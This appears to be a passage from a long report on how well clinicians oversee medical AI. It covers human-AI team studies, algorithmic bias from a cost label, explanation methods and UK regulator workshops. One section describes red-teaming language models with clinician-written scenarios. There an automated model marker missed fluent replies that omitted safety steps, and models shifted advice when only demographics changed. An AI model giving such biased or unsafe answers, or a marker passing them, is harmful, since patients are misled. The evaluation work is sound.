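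Agweyu and colleagues found no serious harm that they could attribute to the tool, and consultations took a median of 11 minutes with or without it. The tool costs four US cents per patient, so it would be worth using for even a small benefit. One of the researchers cautions in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that the findings may not apply to richer countries, where the standard of care is already high.

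### Doctors with AI compared with AI alone

Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies of clinicians working with various kinds of medical AI. Clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, but fewer than half of the clinician-AI teams beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Medical Economics quotes the review's conclusion that the teams did not outperform the AI alone.

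The same article argues that once AI is reliably better than doctors at a task, putting a doctor back in the loop will tend to do harm. It bases this on the review and on 106 experiments analysed by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which adding AI improved results when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the AI's results worse when the AI was better.

That follows from the formula for combined error if doctors keep overriding correct outputs at the same rate. Language models have also improved much since GPT-4o, so the AI may now do better than the doctor on more tasks. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that in a 2024 trial of 50 physicians, a language model alone already scored higher than both the physicians who used it (76%) and those who did not (74%).

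But a hospital has to know that the AI is better on its own patients before it can act on this, and most of the evidence comes from written cases. In those cases, someone has already collected the history and selected the relevant facts. In a clinic, the doctor does that work, and comparisons based on written cases don't measure how well she does it.

The experiments may underestimate how well doctors would do with practice. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers that reported the 106 experiments and attributes their disappointing results to insufficient attention to human learning in the experimental designs. A doctor has some chance of improving only if she finds out which of her overrides were mistakes. Even then, she may not learn much. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a 2026 study, reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence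 that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

The order of work made some difference in the 52 studies. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI passed the case to the other. This does not quite test the effect of judging first, because a doctor can form her own view and still have the AI's output beside her when she decides. Neither this review nor the heart-sound experiment shows that changing the order is enough to make oversight reliable.

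Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians produced better documentation with a language model, but factual error rates were still about 26% to 36%. Across the three studies that measured time, using a model saved no time overall. The authors call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

### Testing models before doctors use them

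Clinicians can also look for a model's errors before anyone relies on it, when they have more time and can write cases to expose particular weaknesses. In HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, physicians wrote the criteria for a good answer to each of many health conversations, and a language model marks answers against those criteria. This lets developers apply doctors' judgement to far more answers than doctors could read, but someone has to check the model's marking.

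*A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026) shows what an automated marker can miss. Three clinicians wrote the scenarios, and the researchers ran 690 of them on 11 language models. GPT-5, which was also one of the models tested, marked the responses first. Human reviewers then checked 760 of them (about 10%), including all those from high-risk scenarios and a random sample of routine ones.

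Most of the reviewers' corrections concerned dangerous situations, such as suicidal thoughts, chest pain and drug interactions. The automated marker had given too much credit to responses that sounded kind but left out a necessary safety step. This kind of omission in fluent text is hard to spot in a drafted reply. The reviewers had a list of what to look for and knew that the cases were tests, advantages that a doctor answering messages lacks.

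Average scores hid some of the worst failures. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 out of 1 but scored zero on at least one scenario. Feier and colleagues, who work for a company that sells medical AI, argue that a model's worst answers matter more for safety than its average. However, a zero on a deliberately difficult case does not show how often patients would encounter such a failure.

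Human and automated markers also disagreed in the Kenyan study. Physicians who reviewed the 2025 visits found 13% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult, while GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, found 22% fewer. The model may have favoured notes that another model had helped to shape, or the physicians may have marked less consistently, which would make a real difference look smaller. The two percentages aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, so a developer who replaces physicians with an automated marker needs to compare them on the same cases first.

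In some of Feier's scenarios, the researchers changed a patient's demographic details but not the medical facts. The reviewers found that some models changed their recommendations for no clinical reason, and the automated marker did not always detect this. The reviewers could see the change because they had both versions of the case.

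## Whether clinicians correct biased tools

A doctor at work has one patient in front of her and, unlike reviewers who can compare two versions of a case, cannot see what a tool would have advised for someone else. If the tool serves some groups of patients worse than others, she has to notice this without that comparison.

### A care-management algorithm that predicted cost

American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used commercial algorithm of this kind at a large academic hospital, using scores and health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015.

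The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and past costs, but not the patient's race. It predicted what the patient's care would cost the following year, and the health system treated a high predicted cost as a sign of high need. Sicker people generally cost more, but Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They had less surgery and fewer specialist appointments, but more emergency visits and dialysis. The researchers suggest several reasons. Poor patients can struggle to get to appointments or take time off work even when insured, and Black patients have less trust in the health system, partly because of how it has treated them.

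Two hypothetical women have equally severe diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease. The White patient sees a specialist regularly, and her care costs $8,000 a year. The Black patient can't leave work for the appointments, and her care costs $6,200. If the programme takes everyone with a predicted cost above $7,000, then even with perfect predictions it will admit the first woman and leave out the second, who already gets less care. For the second woman to qualify, her care would have to cost over $800 more, perhaps because she became ill enough to need an ambulance. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* makes the same point by comparing patients with equal costs: a Black patient whose care costs $5,000 is on average sicker than a White patient whose care costs the same.

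Black patients at the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above that score with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

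The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, so anyone who had checked it against that target would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The algorithm was biased because the health system used costs as a proxy for illness.

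### What the doctors did with the list

Doctors had a say in who joined the programme. The health system automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of the score. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who received information from the patients' records and considered whether each patient would benefit. One of the researchers explained in the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias* that doctors were simply asked which of these patients needed help, while nobody considered the patients in roughly the bottom half. The doctors could therefore choose freely from the list, with no recommendation to defer to, but they couldn't add a sick patient whom the algorithm had left off it.

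Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who joined the program with those whom other rules would have chosen, to see what difference the doctors made. Each row of the table describes a group equal to 1.3% of the sample. "Sickest" means the patients whom the researchers' own model predicted would have the most active chronic conditions.

| How the programme chooses patients | Share who are Black | Share of all chronic conditions in the sample |
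|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| The sickest among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| The sickest overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The Black share of the patients who joined was 0.9 percentage points higher than random choice would have produced, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.83). Choosing the sickest patients overall would have raised that share by 10.9 points. Even if the doctors caused the whole 0.9-point increase, they undid only about 8% of the bias by this measure.

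The third row shows that doctors could have closed 8.6 of the 10.9 points, about four-fifths of the gap, by choosing the sickest patients at each score. They wouldn't have needed to think about race or suspect the algorithm of bias. Yet the patients who joined had no more chronic illness than a random selection with similar scores (3.3% of the total, compared with 3.4%).

This may be too harsh on the doctors, because enrolment also depended on things they didn't control, such as the patient's practice and whether she had stayed on the same insurance plan. Only 1.3% of the sample enrolled, although 3% should have scored above the threshold for automatic selection, so many patients the software selected evidently never took part. Some doctors may also have looked for patients a nurse could help, who aren't always the sickest. Whatever the reasons, having doctors in the process did very little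 to correct the bias.

### Changing what the algorithm predicts

The researchers then tried correcting the algorithm itself. They trained three models on the same data in the same way and changed only the label, which is the outcome a model learns to predict. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| What the model predicts | Share who are Black | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
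|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

A developer could have defended any of these labels as a reasonable measure of who would benefit. Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, but it identified fewer of the most expensive patients.

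When the researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then tried a label that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The 84% isn't directly comparable with the 8% that doctors achieved, because it refers to illnesses rather than places in the programme. Still, both analyses support changing the label over relying on doctors, and Obermeyer and colleagues reach the same conclusion.

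### Diagnosis with a deliberately biased model

The care-management study couldn't show what the same doctors would have decided without the algorithm. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised experiment that could, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from hospitals in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, a news publication for hospital doctors, 226 of them saw an AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone.

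Each participant read up to nine written cases of acute respiratory failure (sudden failure of the lungs) and judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting obstruction of the airways). Two cases had no AI prediction, to set a baseline (HealthDay, 2023), and six had one. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from a systematically biased one. The explanations were images that highlighted the regions a prediction was based on.

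The clinicians' accuracy was 4.4 percentage points above their baseline without AI when they used the standard model with its explanations. It was 11.3 points below that baseline when they used the biased model, and Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not reduce the harm.

A hospital could easily overlook a loss of this kind. Suppose its model works like the standard one for 90% of patients and like the biased one for the other 10%. If the experiment's figures applied there, clinicians' accuracy would rise by about 2.8 points overall:

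$$0.9 \times 4.4 - 0.1 \times 11.3 \approx 2.8$$

The hospital would report an improvement even though its clinicians diagnosed one in ten patients less accurately than before. Overall accuracy would still improve as long as the badly served group made up less than 28% of patients.

As in the experiments on language models, the cases were presented in writing. A doctor at the bedside could learn more about the patient but would have less time to think about the diagnosis.

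### Why a highlighted image may not reveal bias

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that drove a model's prediction. It is a local explanation, meaning it explains one output for one patient. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024), in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, repeat a common warning that these maps can indicate which part of an image influenced the model, but not what the model detected there.

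Suppose a model has learned to diagnose pneumonia too readily in old people, whose age it can infer from a chest X-ray. For an 85-year-old patient, the map meant to explain the model's diagnosis highlights the lower left lung. A doctor would look for pneumonia there anyway, so the map seems sensible and may reassure her. She can't tell from it whether the model responded to signs of infection or signs of age there.

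A saliency map is more useful when it highlights something clearly irrelevant to the diagnosis. Abgrall and colleagues describe how DeGrave's team found that some models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays relied on details such as the letter "R" that marks the right side of the image. The team used saliency maps and a second technique that alters images to show which features separate one diagnosis from another. But the team was looking for faults in the models, whereas a doctor reading one X-ray is trying to diagnose a patient.

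Explanations are easier to judge when the inputs have names. Another model in the same article predicted deaths in intensive care from many items in the record, and one of its strongest predictors was a visit from a priest. Any clinician can see why that would predict death, and why the prediction would go wrong if priests changed their visiting habits.

Even so, a list of named inputs would probably not have exposed the flaw in the care-management algorithm. Doctors would have seen no mention of race, only past costs, diagnoses and medicines, which all look like reasonable signs of need. The fault was in the label, which an explanation of the inputs does not test.

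Global explanations, which show which inputs matter to a model across all patients, have the same limitation. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends them for finding systematic bias, such as a disproportionate influence of age or race, and suggests combining them with measures of fairness between groups. Those measures would also help with a biased label, but only if someone compared the model's scores with patients' actual health.

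### Better explanations and more training

Jabbour and colleagues tested only one type of explanation, and a better one might help clinicians more. Jabbour said in Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that there was "still a lot to be done" to develop tools that clinicians can understand.

The evidence for other types of explanation is not yet encouraging. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a saliency map as well, but the last increase was not statistically significant. In another study in the review, 118 people each saw one of three randomly assigned types of explanation. Understanding, trust and satisfaction were highest among those who saw counterfactual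 explanations, which show how an image would have to change for the AI to give a different answer. These might help doctors notice bias by showing, for example, that making a patient look younger changed the diagnosis. But the participants were not experts, and an explanation that made people trust a biased model more would do harm.

Abgrall and colleagues report a related concern that clinicians seem less able to correct a model's major errors when it comes with explanations, perhaps because they have too much information to take in. Researchers can test whether clinicians use an explanation at all by replacing it with nonsense. If clinicians follow the recommendation just as readily, they are not using the explanation to check it. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the reasons that an AI gave for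 its insulin doses and showed them to clinicians without telling them. The study used ten cases, which are too few to settle the question, but developers could run the same test on any tool before claiming that its explanations make it safer.

It is similarly doubtful that training would solve the problem. The doctors in the 2025 trial in Pakistan did worse when the advice contained errors, despite their training, and few participants in the 2026 heart-sound experiment mentioned unprompted that the AI was failing. Failures that affect only some patients would presumably be harder to notice. But neither experiment tested bias between groups, and both gave participants little idea of where to expect mistakes. Telling doctors that a particular tool often misses heart failure in women might help more than a general course, because they would know which outputs to doubt. That kind of warning is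 only possible once someone has discovered the tool's bias.

### Too few patients to see a pattern

A doctor is unlikely to discover a tool's bias from her own patients. Suppose the tool misses 10% of ill patients in a larger group and 20% in a smaller one. If she uses it in a year on 40 ill patients from the larger group and 10 from the smaller, it misses on average four of the 40 and two of the 10.

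She can conclude very little from two misses. If the tool missed 10% of ill patients in both groups, she would still have a 26% chance of seeing two or more misses among the 10. With the biased tool, she has a 38% chance of seeing one or none. By the usual sample-size formula, she would need about 115 ill patients from the smaller group and 460 from the larger to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Seeing that many would take her more than 11 years. Thirty doctors with similar patients could do it in about five months if they pooled their records, so a hospital is much better placed to check. This matters in countries such as the United States, where anti-discrimination law gives health providers a duty over such tools.

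The example also assumes that the doctor learns of every miss. In practice, a patient the tool wrongly cleared may go home and turn up months later at another hospital.

Even a doctor who sees many patients could draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose a tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in two groups of 1,000 people, but 10% of the first group and 20% of the second are ill.

| | First group | Second group |
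|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged | 90 | 180 |
| Healthy people flagged | 90 | 80 |
| Flags that are correct | 50% | 69% |

The doctor would find that half of the tool's flags were wrong in the first group and fewer than a third were wrong in the second. She might conclude that the tool is biased against the first group, although it detects illness equally well in both.

Two common definitions of fairness conflict here. Let $A$ be a patient's group, $Y$ her true condition and $\hat{Y}$ the tool's prediction. The first definition, equalised odds, requires people with the same condition to have the same chance of a correct prediction in every group:

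$$P(\hat{Y}=y \mid A=a,\, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=y \mid A=a',\, Y=y)$$

The other, calibration, requires a prediction to be equally trustworthy in every group:

$$P(Y=y \mid A=a,\, \hat{Y}=y) = P(Y=y \mid A=a',\, \hat{Y}=y)$$

The tool in the table satisfies equalised odds but not calibration. As Loftus, Russell and colleagues explain in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), a tool can't satisfy both except in special cases, such as when it makes no errors or when the condition is equally common in both groups. Somebody therefore has to decide which matters more for a given tool. If a missed case is deadly and a false alarm leads only to a second look, equal sensitivity probably matters more than equally trustworthy flags.

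Liu, Ning and colleagues (2023) point out in *A translational perspective towards clinical AI fairness* that comparisons between groups suit hospital managers and public health officials, whereas a clinician is responsible for an individual patient. The clinician is more likely to ask whether the tool treats that patient as it would treat a similar one. Regulators and clinicians can therefore ask for different kinds of fairness.

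Developers can test that second kind of fairness without waiting for more patients by changing only the patient's group in a case, as Feier's team did with language models. But Liu and colleagues (2023) warn that changing only a patient's sex may produce a "phantom" who could hardly exist, because men and women differ biologically. Even the care-management algorithm would have passed this test, because race was not an input and changing it couldn't change the score.

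### What clinicians can add

Clinicians are better placed to question how a tool was built than to detect bias while using it. *From Algorithm to Bedside* lists questions for clinicians to ask before trusting a tool, including whether the developers studied "patients like mine" and how they defined the label. Doctors can often answer these from their medical knowledge, without counting the tool's errors.

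A clinician may recognise that a tool relies on a bad proxy. Liver specialists use a score called MELD to decide who needs a transplant most urgently. One of its inputs is creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Women usually have less creatinine than men, but the score applies the same standard to both. According to Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness*, the score therefore underestimates kidney problems in women and makes them less likely to get a transplant. They suggest instead measuring cystatin C, which depends less on sex. A data scientist could find the disparity in the records, but would need medical knowledge to explain it and suggest a replacement.

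Clinicians may also notice that a group is missing from the data. A dermatologist who looks through the training images for a skin cancer tool can see that nearly all of them show pale skin, and will know that the disease looks different on dark skin.

Labels can be implausible for medical reasons too. Doctors underdiagnose depression after childbirth among minority patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. A model trained on recorded diagnoses will count the women whom doctors missed as healthy, and will then miss similar women. A clinician who works with these patients might suspect that the recorded rate is too low. The error would not show in the model's measured accuracy, because the test data would contain the same mistakes.

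Clinical knowledge can also help distinguish a bias from a real difference between groups. Liu and colleagues (2023) give the example of an American calculator that predicts whether a donated kidney will fail. It assigns a higher risk to kidneys from Black donors than to otherwise identical ones, so fewer of their kidneys qualify for transplant. Critics called this unfair, but later research suggested that genetic factors might justify some of the difference. Liu and colleagues would rather replace race in the calculator with those genetic factors, so that Black donors without them would no longer be assigned a higher risk.

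A model's accurate predictions can also reflect an injustice. In Singapore, researchers found that women from one ethnic group had worse outcomes from breast cancer. These women had delayed seeking help for cultural reasons, so doctors diagnosed them later. Adjusting a model to predict equal outcomes would have hidden this problem from clinics, which can try to reach the women earlier if they know about the delay.

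Clinicians rarely get the chance to make these contributions, at least in published research. Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 467 studies of fairness in medical AI and found that only 33 (7%) documented clinician involvement.

| Clinicians' role | Studies |
|---|---|
| Evaluating and validating a model's outputs | 16 |
| Taking part in experiments on AI-supported decisions | 12 |
| Giving feedback to refine the system | 5 |

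In 28 of the 33 studies, clinicians judged a model's outputs or took part in experiments with it, mostly too late to question the label. More than 33 studies may have involved clinicians, because a paper can have a doctor as co-author without describing what she contributed. But two-thirds of the 467 studies used only public datasets, so many of the researchers had no hospital of their own where they could ask what the records meant.

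Most of the studies also did not measure the kind of fault found in the care-management algorithm. Of the 435 that compared groups, only 14 checked calibration. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by checking whether the same score meant the same level of illness in Black and White patients. They would have missed it if they had checked calibration against costs instead, as the algorithm's designers might naturally have done.

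Two of the four researchers on that study, Obermeyer and Powers, worked in hospital medical departments. They knew enough about healthcare to doubt that cost was a good measure of need, but they also had records covering 100,000 patient-years, which no doctor choosing patients from a list could have seen.

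## What clinicians told the UK regulator about explanations and fairness

A regulator can ask clinicians what they need to know about an AI tool before anyone uses it on patients. In the United Kingdom, the regulator is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which treats software as a medical device if its purpose is diagnosis, treatment or monitoring. The MHRA convened a group of clinicians, regulators and data scientists to examine three prediction models and several ways of explaining them. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's reactions over four workshops.

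The group had 18 members, including five from the MHRA and three computer scientists from Brunel University London. Most of the others worked for health service bodies or health companies. Alattal and colleagues list the members' employers but not their professions, so it isn't clear how many were practising clinicians. All six of the paper's authors were also members, so the reactions it reports include those of some people who built the models and wrote the paper.

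### Three models of heart attack risk

The researchers used 10,000 synthetic patient records that resemble anonymised ones from UK general practice. Each record had 22 variables, such as age, smoking and long-term illnesses. The models sorted patients into high and low risk of a heart attack, and the researchers counted patients as high-risk if their records showed a heart attack.

They compared a logistic regression, a random forest and a neural network. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each built from a random part of the data. A neural network passes the data through layers of simple calculations that together are hard to follow.

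| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags that were correct | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 78% | 85% | 46% | 0.90 |
| Random forest | 83% | 97% | 83% | 0.96 |
| Neural network | 75% | 85% | 43% | 0.80 |

The neural network, the hardest of the three models to understand, did no better than logistic regression on any measure and worse on most, although developers often defend opaque models as more accurate.

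The regulators in the group wanted developers to choose simple models when these perform about as well as complex ones. That rule does not settle the choice between logistic regression and the random forest. The random forest raised a fifth as many false alarms, and the regulators were willing to call a small forest simple, but nobody can read through a large set of trees and see why they flagged a patient. The clinicians were less interested in how the models worked. They wanted to know that a model performed well overall and that a regulator had approved it.

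### Ranking a model's inputs

The researchers gave the group a global explanation of each model, which ranked the model's inputs. They produced each ranking with a different method.

For logistic regression they used odds ratios. If the probability of a heart attack is $p$, the odds are $p/(1-p)$. In the formula given earlier for the first Epic model, each input has a weight $b_i$, and raising that input by one unit multiplies the odds by its odds ratio, $e^{b_i}$. The largest odds ratio, 53.4, was for an input called "angina heart attack". A one-unit increase in this input raises a predicted risk of 2% to about 52%. A doctor might ask whether the input includes earlier heart attacks, because a model that mainly picks out people who have already had one would give her little information.

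The random forest's ranking measured how well each input separated the patients. Each branch of a tree splits patients into two groups, for instance by age. If a share $p$ of a group is high-risk, the group's "Gini impurity" is $2p(1-p)$, which is zero when all or none of its members are high-risk and highest when half are. An input's score is the reduction in impurity from its splits. Age scored 780, angina 730, and weight and blood pressure about 300 each.

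The researchers measured permutation importance for the neural network by shuffling one input's values among patients and checking how much worse the model performed. Shuffling the angina input lowered sensitivity by 0.15, so the network would find about 60 of every 100 high-risk patients instead of 75. Shuffling age lowered sensitivity by 0.105.

| Rank | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network |
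|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Angina | Age | Angina |
| 2 | Atrial fibrillation | Angina | Age |
| 3 | Rheumatoid arthritis | Weight | Atrial fibrillation |
| 4 | Kidney disease | Blood pressure | Kidney disease |
| 5 | Living in the North East | Variation in blood pressure | Smoking |

The regulators saw these differences as a reason to compare several models before choosing one, and wanted clinicians to judge whether the top inputs made medical sense. But some of the differences may come from the ranking methods. An odds ratio describes the effect of a one-unit change in an input, which for age could be one year. An odds ratio of 1.1 per year looks small beside 2.24 for rheumatoid arthritis, but over 30 years it multiplies the odds by about 17. That could be why age is missing from the first column. Permutation importance works on any model, so using it for all three would have made the comparison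 fairer.

### The North East of England

In the logistic regression, living in the North East had an odds ratio of 1.98 (95% confidence interval 1.51 to 2.68) and ranked above a previous stroke, heavy smoking and type 2 diabetes. A patient with a 10% risk elsewhere would have a risk of about 18% in the North East with an otherwise identical record.

The performance figures covered all patients together, so nobody could see whether the models worked equally well in each region. Alattal and colleagues do not record anyone raising this as a question of fairness. The regulators did ask about fairness in general, and wanted developers to find out which subgroups a model works badly for and name them in its documentation. Everyone in the workshops, including the clinicians, wanted health professionals to learn when concerns about fairness or safety should stop them using a model.

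The effect of region might be legitimate. If people in the North East have more heart attacks because of poverty or working conditions that aren't in the record, including region could direct preventive care to patients who need it. Measuring those conditions directly would be better, for the same reason that researchers proposed replacing race with genetic factors in the kidney donor calculator. The effect could also come from differences in how practices record illness, or from how the synthetic patients were generated. A ranking can prompt someone to investigate these possibilities but can't distinguish between them, and apparently nobody investigated in this case.

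### Explaining one patient's prediction

For local explanations of the neural network, the researchers used LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The software makes many slightly altered copies of a patient's record, perhaps with a lower weight or without diabetes, and collects the network's prediction for each. It then looks for a simple weighted sum of the inputs, $g$, that stays as close as possible to the network's predictions, $f$:

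$$\min_g \sum_i w_i\,[f(z_i)-g(z_i)]^2$$

Here $z_i$ is one of the altered copies, and $w_i$ is larger the more closely that copy resembles the real patient. A bar chart of the weights in $g$ shows which inputs pushed this prediction towards high or low risk. Because the copies are random, two runs can give different explanations for the same prediction, so the researchers ran LIME 20 times for each patient they showed.

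The group looked at two patients over 75 whom the network had classed as high-risk, each with 97% confidence. The first had angina, and the prediction was correct. The second had atrial fibrillation, kidney disease and a previous stroke, and weighed more than 91.8 kilograms. This patient had no recorded heart attack, so the prediction counted as a false positive.

A doctor could not have spotted the error from the explanation, because everything it listed is a real risk factor. Clinicians and regulators thought the 97% figure would usefully make a doctor more confident in the correct prediction, but they found it troubling when the prediction was wrong. They would have worried more about a confident prediction of low risk for a patient who was about to have a heart attack.

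Three in every 100 predictions made with 97% confidence should be wrong, so one confident mistake does not prove that the confidence figures are unreliable. But 57% of the network's flags were false alarms, so either most flags came with much lower confidence or the network's confidence was badly inflated. The researchers could have checked by counting how many of the 97% predictions were correct. They recommend investigating confident errors but do not report such a count.

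The data scientists thought LIME's charts were simple, but the clinicians did not. They said that working out how a combination of factors added up to a diagnosis would take too long in a busy clinic.

### What would have to change

The researchers produced counterfactual explanations with ExMatrix, which searches the random forest's trees for the smallest changes to a patient's record that would move the patient from high to low risk. The original display shows the paths through every tree, and the group found it overwhelming. A simplified bar chart was easier, but clinicians thought it would also take considerable time to use.

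The group also objected to the chart's suggested changes. For one high-risk patient, these were removing angina, type 2 diabetes and erectile dysfunction, and making the patient younger. The group agreed that doctors can't change a patient's age, sex or much of their medical history. Alattal and colleagues suggest trying DiCE, a method that lets developers rule out impossible changes.

That would remove the absurd suggestions, but the remaining suggestions would still describe the model, and a doctor could mistake them for treatment advice. Erectile dysfunction, for instance, is often an early sign of narrowed arteries. Deleting it from the record might change the model's answer, but relieving it with a drug would not necessarily make a heart attack less likely.

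The clinicians were right to reject changes to fixed characteristics as a guide to treatment. But a developer who removed such changes altogether could no longer use them to test for bias, for instance by changing a patient's recorded region from the North East to another.

### What each group asked for

| | Regulators | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | The simplest that performs comparably | Good overall performance and regulatory approval |
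| Explanation of the whole model | Rankings of inputs for several models | A short briefing on the data and clinical assumptions before first use |
| Explanation of one prediction | Little interest, provided clinicians can use it safely | Wanted, if it is quick to read |
| Fairness | Performance in subgroups, with weaknesses documented | Training in when not to use the model, which regulators also wanted |

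Clinicians and regulators were partly relying on each other. Clinicians wanted the assurance of regulatory approval, while regulators wanted clinicians to check that a model's reasoning fitted medical knowledge. Both could miss a fault, such as a badly chosen label, if each assumed the other had looked for it.

The clinicians' request for a briefing on data and assumptions seems sensible, because it could help them recognise a bad proxy like the one in the care-management algorithm. Developers can give clinicians that information once, before they start using the tool, when they have time to think about it.

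### The pilot with eight clinicians

The researchers then tested the explanations on eight practising clinicians from outside the expert group. Each clinician read the records of ten synthetic patients, one at a time, judged whether each patient was at high or low risk, and gave the main reasons. After each judgement, the clinician saw the neural network's prediction, its confidence and the explanations, and could reconsider.

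Alattal and colleagues report an overall improvement in accuracy but no final score. The majority verdicts they describe make it possible to infer one.

| Patients | Number | Majority of clinicians right at first | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a heart attack on record | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Without one | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| All | 10 | 6 | 8 |

The clinicians and the AI disagreed about six patients. The AI correctly classed four of them as low-risk when the clinicians did not, and it got the other two wrong. The clinicians switched to the AI's answer in five of the six cases, and one of those changes was a mistake. They must therefore have corrected four of their own errors and adopted one of the AI's, which took them from six right out of ten to nine (6 + 4 − 1).

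If this reconstruction is correct, the clinicians and the AI did better together than either did alone. Fewer than half of the clinician-AI teams in the pooled studies described earlier did so. But ten cases are weak evidence. If the AI's advice had been worthless and each of the five moves had been equally likely to help or to harm, at least four would have helped 19% of the time. The pilot is even weaker evidence on how well clinicians catch the AI's errors, because the AI made only two errors, one of which the clinicians resisted.

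It isn't certain which error the clinicians adopted. Alattal and colleagues write that the AI "inaccurately diagnosed a high-risk case". This more naturally means that the AI classed a high-risk patient as low-risk and the clinicians, who had been right, went along with it. But it could also mean that the AI classed a low-risk patient as high-risk. The first mistake might lead a doctor to send a patient home without preventive treatment, while the second would lead to unnecessary tests or drugs. The regulators saw the episode as a sign of automation bias or poorly calibrated trust.

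The choice of cases also made the AI's high-risk verdicts look more reliable than they were, and its low-risk verdicts less reliable. The clinical team chose four correct high-risk verdicts and one wrong one, so 80% were correct in the pilot, compared with 43% in the full test. One in five low-risk verdicts was wrong in the pilot, but fewer than one in 20 would be wrong at the rates in the full test.

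A more basic problem is that the researchers judged risk by whether a heart attack had occurred. One patient whom the AI "correctly" classed as low-risk was 84 and had a history of stroke. Five of the eight clinicians cited the stroke as an important risk factor, which seems reasonable. A patient with a 30% risk of a heart attack will probably not have one, but a doctor should still treat that patient as high-risk. Some of the clinicians' four initial mistakes may therefore have been sound judgements, and some of the apparent improvement may have come from abandoning them. The regulators also noted that some of these patients might have had heart attacks after the records ended.

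The pilot also does not show that the explanations helped, because the clinicians saw the AI's verdict, confidence and explanation together, and no comparison group saw the verdict alone. The clinicians might have changed the same answers without any explanation. In the larger randomised experiment on acute respiratory failure, explanations did not offset the harm from a biased model.

### The AI Airlock and OncoFlow

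The MHRA returned to explanations in the AI Airlock, a programme in which manufacturers test medical AI with the regulator's help before the rules for it are settled. On 18 March 2025 the regulator held an online workshop for people from the health service, government, universities and industry. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* summarises what they said and states that it is not a formal policy position.

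Participants agreed that different people need different explanations. Developers need enough detail to fix faults, and regulators need evidence that the system is safe. Clinicians need to see whether a suggestion fits medical practice, and patients need a plain account of how a decision about their health was made. Too little detail could encourage blind trust, but too much could overwhelm people and lower their confidence. The group favoured displays that start with a summary and let users open further detail.

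They were less sure that explanations would let a person catch an AI's mistakes. Some asked how anyone could detect errors in an AI's logic in practice, and how much effort clinicians should spend verifying it. One suggestion was to have a second AI check the first, but a participant asked how people would know which was right if the two disagreed, and what would happen if both were wrong. The group also noted that clinicians may start to doubt their own judgement when they override an AI, as the participants in the heart-sound experiment seem to have done.

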